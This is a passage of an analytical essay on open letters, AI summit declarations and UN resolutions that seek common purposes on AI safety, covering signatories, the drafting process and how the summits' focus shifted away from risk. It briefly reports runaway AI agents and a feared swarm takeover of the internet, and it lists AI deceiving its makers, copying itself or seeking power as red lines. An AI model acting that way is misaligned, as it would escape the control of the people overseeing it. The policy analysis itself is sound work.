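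ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of the letter's supposed signatories denied any involvement, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who rejected its premise. False names are a serious problem for an open statement because the list of signatories is most of the evidence readers have about who accepts it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for much less. Its whole statement was that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It addressed no one in particular and proposed no measures. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, as did Bengio, several Chinese scientists and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. LeCun again did not sign.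 He thought it was too early to discuss the safety of superhuman AI before anyone could design a system as clever as a dog.

### Did the sentence make the worry common knowledge?

Many researchers already took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously before the extinction statement, so its admirers are not quite right to call the worry "fringe" when they credit the statement with making it common knowledge. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 738 machine learning researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5%. But researchers who took the risk seriously had little public evidence that their colleagues did too, and even less that the heads of the labs did.

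Officials soon cited the warning. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the sentence in her annual address that September and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety. He then said that people need not lose sleep over the threat and that some experts thought it would never happen.

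Sunak's speech shows that after 2023 a politician could assume everyone had heard that leading experts feared extinction, but not that everyone shared the fear. The statement was not the only cause. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before its publication, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had also attracted attention in the preceding months.

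Critics thought the attention was harmful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had already accused the pause letter's organisers of dwelling on imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and filled the internet with synthetic media. A *Nature* editorial argued in June 2023 that talk of doomsday drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

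Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is fairly good evidence that the critics are wrong about the public. It is weaker evidence about officials, who have limited time and staff and could hold a summit on one problem and leave the other to a working group.

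### A channel between Chinese and Western scientists

Most signatories of the early letters were Western. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who draft a joint statement at each meeting. The group met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Bengio and Andrew Yao attend regularly. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

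In Beijing the participants named several red lines. They wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. In Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to pay for research on how to verify each other's claims about safety.

The participants cannot commit the US or Chinese government, but some have access to people who can. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, chairs a Chinese government committee of experts on AI governance. The Chinese government also allowed two of the meetings to take place in China, which suggests that it tolerates the project, though a government risks very little by hosting a discussion of red lines.

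### The Red Lines call and its deadline

Many of the same scientists signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree on international limits for AI and have them operating, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. People tend to be freer to sign such statements after they leave office, when they no longer have the power to carry them out.

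The organisers offered examples of limits, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but left scientists and diplomats to define the actual limits. This probably made the statement easier to sign.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its individual signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed. None of the three labs signed as a company. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, signed as an organisation, and its founder, Jie Tang, signed as an individual.

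No such agreement existed in early December 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Governments had therefore not yet concluded such a pact.

The organisers' own plan could hardly have met the deadline, because it ended with the start of the work that the call wanted finished. Its last step was for the General Assembly to invite negotiations by the end of 2026, or for a group of willing states to start them. The organisers had also hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, but they report only a workshop for that occasion.

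They can point to smaller results. In the first six months they held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up every time:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- threats to children's safety

The organisers see potential convergence in this list of topics, but governments can agree that cyberattacks are dangerous while disagreeing about which models to forbid. The United States, the most important addressee, was hostile from the start. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised global control of AI.

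### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a shorter, stricter statement in October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included religious leaders, five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

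None of the heads of the leading labs signed. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed the text as too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, since the signatories named no one to impose the prohibition or to decide when scientists and the public had agreed to lift it. But the text could show politicians that opposition to superintelligence wasn't confined to one party or profession.

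### Letters from inside the labs

By early 2026, the labs' own employees were writing open letters. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure. Staff have more influence over their employer than over a foreign government, because a lab that ignores its researchers may lose them to a competitor.

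Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The signatories warned that labs might be close to automating AI research and that the results could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow such research.

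The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which that GitHub user saved on the first day, lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in a post by the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the names on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

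| Employer | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, but a much larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, which is unusual for such a letter. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent.

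The letter's many signatories did not all agree about slowing AI development. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Ball, who had joined OpenAI since dismissing the superintelligence statement, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down.

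Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He objected to its opening, which dwelt on AI's potential benefits, and to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's security problems to the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have lost signatures. Both are probably right. The wording let people with very different fears sign together, so we can infer little from the signatures about what any one of them would support in a crisis.

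### Amodei's two calls

On 4 September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI used the letter's phrase in a text published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and asked the labs to work together.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later. He had two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. In his view, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

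1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

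Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Unlike an ordinary signatory, a chief executive can commit a company in this way. Anyone secretly racing would avoid letting evaluators into the building.

VandeHei and Allen write that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Musk's support the same day. His support is notable given xAI's absence in July, though agreeing with a direction commits a company to very little.

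Politicians in Washington were less welcoming. Saunders (2026) reported in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. By late October, lawmakers had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

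On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles under which Congress would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and evaluators inside every frontier lab. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and the government could block a training run or a release. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic had delayed training its own next model. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capabilities the same day.

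The September essay relied partly on example and agreement. By November Amodei had concluded that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," and he was using an open statement to ask for the authority that such statements lack.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant company with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

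Sacks had been suspicious since September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off the new wave of concern. He told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that he wanted product liability to hold the labs accountable, rather than a system of government approval.

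Critics on the left share the suspicion but want a different remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

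Amodei had said in September that Anthropic faces this accusation whenever it argues for regulation. In November he defended the company's record more generally, writing that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

A more specific reply is that the rules need not cover small firms. Amodei wrote about frontier legislation, and Congress could set a threshold. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those anyone can download and alter. These two replies conflict. Exempting small models leaves a gap if they are dangerous, but if the law covers them, Sacks is right that the cost will fall hardest on small companies.

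His alternatives have weaknesses of their own. Liability works poorly against a disaster that would cost more than the responsible company owns, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. Telling each lab to slow down by itself ignores why it hesitates, which is that its competitors may keep going. Labs that agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, so they may really need the government's permission for that.

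The suspicion is harder to dismiss when it concerns competition between the big labs. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A trailing lab, or China, could read that as a proposal to freeze the race while Anthropic and the United States are ahead, even if the danger is as great as he believes.

### Acceptance and publicity

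The leaders of the three best-known American labs have been most willing to sign when a text asked for least.

| Text | What it asked for | Signed by Altman, Hassabis or Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | A halt of at least six months | None of them |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Nothing specific | All three |
| Red Lines call (September 2025) | Enforced international limits | None of them |
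| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A prohibition | None of them |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Tools for slowing down later | Amodei |

Given this pattern, a long list of signatures on a statement is weak evidence that those who would have to act accept what it says. Five texts are too few to prove a rule, though, and Amodei's 2026 proposals go well beyond a statement of concern.

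Addressees have accepted even less. The July signatories turned to Washington because no lab could risk slowing down alone, and Sacks and Johnson put the responsibility back on the labs. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic. Each side has now publicly said the other should act, and both can wait without disagreeing with the purpose.

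Open statements do much better on publicity. Anyone can read the text and the names, and a signatory at OpenAI knows that colleagues at Google have seen the same page. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. Anonymity weakens this advantage a little, because nearly a quarter of the first day's signatures were anonymous and nobody can ask those signatories what they meant by signing. More seriously, the letter gave American labs no information about their Chinese competitors.

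The July letter also revealed too little for a lab to predict its rivals' conduct. It showed that many of the rivals' employees want the option to slow down, but their companies may never use it.

The number of texts also causes confusion. By late September 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts were calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Others wanted red lines, a ban on superintelligence or an option to slow down later. "Pacing" has spread further than the rest among people with some power over the outcome. Altman, Amodei and the state lawmakers have all used the term, but they haven't agreed on what it requires. Amodei says it does not mean halting training, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the same letter, wrote that the world might soon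 need an indefinite ban.

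## Issuing it as a summit declaration

Unlike most signatories of an open letter, ministers can commit a government to a purpose. Governments have done this at four AI summits since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, each of which produced at least one non-binding declaration. No permanent body runs the summits. The host chooses the subject, and as the hosts changed, the declared purpose moved from preventing a catastrophe to spreading AI as widely as possible.

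### How officials make the text

The host names the summit, picks its themes and invites the guests. Officials then negotiate a draft declaration and may settle almost all of it before leaders arrive.

European Union records show how member states approved the statement for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In November 2024 the European Commission told them that it meant to endorse the summit's statements, and in December they authorised it to negotiate. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission took drafts to national officials three times in January, collected their comments and delivered a final version on 4 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every member state had voted for it by the evening of 6 February.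 Italy's only reservation was that it had too few details about a new AI platform announced in the statement to decide whether to join.

The text changed little in the last ten days. Transformer's *Leaked* published the full draft of 30 January. The version of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), replaces one sentence and adds a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, but is otherwise nearly identical.

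India's summit a year later followed the same pattern. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February 2026, with the letters A, B and C where the endorsing countries would go. India published a nearly identical text eleven days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration was expected on Friday and came out late on Saturday, but since the text had barely changed, rewriting did not cause the delay.

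A leader at a summit therefore mostly has a choice between endorsing a finished text and publicly staying out.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI".

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to base their national policies on it. But they asked very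 little of the labs, and nobody accepted a limit on any model. The declaration said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, as far as the context allowed.

The Seoul summit produced two main texts in May 2024, both reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The summits' focus began to widen beyond safety at Seoul, although people often blame the later Paris summit for the change.

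The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement that described the dangers more precisely than any other text in the series. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Labs signed separate safety commitments.

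The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed both Seoul texts, and China endorsed neither. The ministers' statement came closest to something a lab could act on, so the absence of China, one of the two most important governments, was a serious weakness.

### Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that "action" meant adopting AI and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had to hold presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris.

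The stated purpose was now inclusive and sustainable AI "for People and the Planet". Governments listed six priorities, including wider access to AI, better jobs and less environmental damage. They added a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

Governments left the Seoul thresholds out of the Paris declaration and gave no date for returning to them. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the final text with an early draft. In the draft, governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text, they only noted those commitments and removed a passage on the network of government AI safety institutes. France had endorsed both Seoul texts nine months earlier,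 under the same president.

Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the statement. On 11 February 2025, the summit's closing day, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counted 60. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, and the most prominent countries that did not were the United States and the United Kingdom.

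### Why Washington and London refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with AI's challenge to national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

The US government declined to explain itself, the Law Gazette noted. The best public evidence of its views is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

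Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that the Americans had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections. If the reports are right, the Americans got only the first. The statement omits existential risk but mentions sustainability, energy use and several UN initiatives. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many people blamed the statement's references to diversity and inclusion, which ran against the new administration's politics.

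A redraft with more on security and less on the environment might have pleased both the British and American governments. They would have found it harder to agree on governance, because Britain wanted more clarity about it and the US apparently wanted the UN left out.

Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. The prime minister's office denied it, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". A British trade body for AI companies welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. The next summit gives some reason to doubt that the official explanation was complete.

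### New Delhi

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration from the country's February 2026 AI Impact Summit with a list of endorsers. The declaration opens with the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all humanity shares the benefits. It covers seven themes, from skills and science to energy efficiency, and adds a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses and several sets of guiding principles. Governments mostly "take note" of these.

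The word "voluntary" appears ten times in this short text, and "risk" and "safety" never do. Only one paragraph, on secure and trusted AI, still addresses the original subject. In it, governments recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry. The declaration doesn't mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

The text had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations when it came out on 21 February, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February. The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom.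 It also includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel, which suggests that countries had to concede little to join.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The New Delhi text says no more about national security and is no clearer about global governance. Britain may have lowered its expectations of summits, or thought that a second refusal would annoy India for no gain. But its decision matched the American one both times. Two cases can't settle whether Britain was following the United States, but they make its official explanation look incomplete.

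The American position was odder still, because the United States endorsed the declaration after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he attacked "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and complained that too many international forums maintained an atmosphere of fear. He also warned countries against international efforts that were "purely symbolic", a description critics could easily apply to the declaration.

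Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. This is an inference from Washington's endorsement of the declaration, but the declaration's text supports it. Governments promised to respect national sovereignty, left out the UN and existential risk, and treated AI's environmental impact mainly as a matter of efficiency, which also makes AI cheaper.

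The United States also stood to gain commercially from a call for every country to adopt AI, because its companies lead the market. In the speech, Kratsios announced loans and other support for countries that import American AI, and a corps of volunteers to help them use it.

### Did support grow as the content thinned?

Governments may have gained each new endorsement by removing content from the text. As a rough test, the table shows how often each text contains the word "risk", including in phrases such as "risk-based". The country totals exclude the EU and other organisations.

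| Text | Purpose in brief | Countries | US | China | UK | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Understand and address frontier AI risks | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity together | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Turn those goals into action, including risk thresholds | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | 22 |
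| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | 58 or 60 on 11 February 2025 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share AI's benefits with everyone | 86 on 21 February 2026, later 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The claim fits the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, as the number of endorsers more than tripled while the language of risk vanished. But the guest list also grew. Britain had invited a small group to a closed event at Bletchley, and every country represented there endorsed the declaration. New Delhi drew representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, so some of those present did not endorse the declaration even though it imposed no obligations on them.

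The Seoul summit does not fit the idea that vaguer declarations win more endorsers. The leaders' declaration was vaguer than the ministers' statement and had far fewer endorsers, presumably because fewer leaders took part. Almost as many countries endorsed the ministers' statement as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Paris doesn't fit well either, because France removed substance from the declaration and still lost two governments that had endorsed all the earlier summit texts.

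The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that the big powers can unite around a text with substance. In 2023 the United States, China and the United Kingdom all accepted its use of the word "catastrophic". They did so partly because they promised little beyond studying the problem and writing their own policies, and partly because of American politics. President Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and President Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. That election affected which major powers endorsed the declarations more than any change in wording did.

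### The case for a broader purpose

In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift away" from AI safety talk centred on existential threats. eTrade for all described the summit as a success that had clarified the global debate, even without American and British support.

They have a reasonable case. Most countries have no frontier lab, so a promise to manage frontier risk gives their governments little to do, whereas they can train workers, buy computing power and use AI in clinics and schools. Brookings points out that many also fear that cost, regulation and unsuitable systems will shut them out of AI altogether. The 28 countries at Bletchley also had no special right to decide the purpose for the rest.

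Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the original division of labour is the best answer to this. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the benefits of AI and its wider social effects, and Bletchley added a meeting about the most extreme risks. When the summits turned to development, they took up a subject that many other bodies already covered and left a gap in the discussion of extreme risks.

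Breadth also makes a text less useful as an intent. The New Delhi declaration has seven themes but doesn't rank them. A government choosing between releasing a model cheaply to everyone and keeping it secure would find support for both.

However, a declaration about development can include specific commitments. Rich countries could have promised poorer ones a set amount of computing time by a set date, and anyone could then have checked whether they delivered it. In New Delhi, they instead took note of a voluntary charter. The declaration is weak on both development and safety because it requires no government to do anything it was not already willing to do.

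### Keeping the purpose steady

Grant could hold Sherman to the same purpose for a whole campaign, but the AI summit series has no one with that authority over labs and states. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) blame the series' limited influence on host-set agendas, informal rules and an improvised secretariat. They propose a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, two-track participation, and technical meetings alongside the main event.

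A secretariat would mainly keep track of what earlier summits had promised. Before Paris, it could have reminded every government of the unfinished work on thresholds and asked who was doing it. France could still have left the subject out, but it would have had to do so openly. A secretariat might also help a little with interpretation, if governments let it keep a record of what they had meant. It could not make any government change course, because it would work for the governments whose promises it tracked. The United States might well object to a secretariat. Kratsios has made clear that his government opposes international bureaucracies, so the summit series could lose the American support it has just recovered if it set up a permanent office.

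The history of the summits gives some support to coordinated agendas. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea, and the work on frontier risk continued there. India co-chaired Paris with France, and the emphasis on access and development carried over to New Delhi. The agenda changed sharply between Seoul and Paris, which had no chair in common. These are only three transitions, and hosts may pick partners who already agree with them. Still, making each host share the chair with the previous one would take little effort and no new institution.

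It would also preserve whatever purpose the last host had. That helps only if the purpose was good, and many of the countries that joined in New Delhi would not want to return to the 2023 agenda.

Two tracks would avoid some of this quarrel. A large public summit could deal with access and development while a smaller group worked on frontier AI. After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for a separate safety process because mixing the subjects would water down all of them and because Washington should find it easier to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models. Shortly before the New Delhi declaration, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) found the summit too crowded to govern anything and similarly recommended smaller meetings, where experts and regional groups would work out solutions that governments could later extend at the large summits.

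A small meeting isn't enough by itself. The Seoul Declaration came from a small group that did not include China. A frontier track would need the American and Chinese governments above all, and choosing the other members would cause a separate dispute. The track would come closest to acting as a commander if the same few governments met often enough to notice when someone had abandoned a promise.

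The summits are becoming less frequent. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. The Swiss hosts want developing countries to take part and AI governance to be "operational". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will carry out their plans with a budget of nearly 6 million francs. If governments can revise a shared purpose only once in sixteen months, it will have to be general enough to still apply after AI has changed a great deal.

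### Acceptance and publicity

A summit declaration has a better claim to acceptance than most open letters because its endorsers can pass laws. But only the government of the day accepts the text. The American government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and fifteen months later the next administration's vice president told another summit that he had not come to talk about safety. The governments' declarations on frontier AI were meant to guide the labs' conduct, but the labs did not endorse any of them, so a lab can treat them as promises that only governments made.

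Summit declarations attract long lists of signatories, but only two, Bletchley and New Delhi, have the endorsement of both Washington and Beijing. The Bletchley declaration concerns frontier risk, but the current American administration shows little sympathy for it. That administration does support the New Delhi declaration, which gives a lab no reason to expect restraint from its rivals.

Summits should do very well on publicity, because governments can adopt a text in front of one another. The New Delhi summit fell short of this. It overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant described Chinese attendance as "almost nonexistent". The declaration appeared a day after the summit ended, and governments continued to join it for days. Anyone could read the list of governments, so an American official could see that China had joined, but the two governments had less chance to ask each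 other what they thought they had endorsed.

Another difficulty is that successive declarations set different priorities. A lab that wants to know what governments jointly expect of it would find care with dangerous models in the Bletchley declaration and wide adoption in the New Delhi one. No government has formally withdrawn the older text, and the newer one has three times as many endorsers. Two labs could each cite a declaration, make opposite decisions about releasing the same kind of model, and both have a fair claim to be following the common purpose.

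## Issuing it through the United Nations

Unlike the AI summits, the United Nations has a permanent secretariat and 193 member states, so it can claim to speak for every country. In 2024 and 2025 its General Assembly adopted four texts that set out common purposes for civilian AI. But the Assembly cannot order a state to do anything, and the United States and China can each veto any order from the Security Council.

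### Recommendations and orders

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly start studies, discuss almost any subject and make recommendations. The Assembly also runs much of the UN's own business, so it can create a panel by its own decision. But states are free to ignore it when it "calls upon" them to do something.

The Assembly can adopt a resolution by recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice, or without a vote. To adopt a text without a vote, the Assembly's president asks whether members wish to adopt it, and it passes if nobody objects. Any member can demand a vote, so adoption without one shows only that no government disliked the text enough to oppose it in public. Sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a government has to ask to be listed on the draft.

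A Security Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine of its fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. All UN members must carry out a decision that passes. The Council has no direct authority over companies, but it can require governments to control them. In resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to make it illegal for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A decision on frontier AI could take the same form if no permanent member blocked it.

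### Four texts on civilian AI

The United States led the first text, the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft had 55 sponsors, including the United States, on 11 March 2024, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later. By then the United States had the backing of more than 120 other states, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). The common purpose was trustworthy AI that would speed up progress on the UN's 17 development goals and narrow the digital divide between countries.

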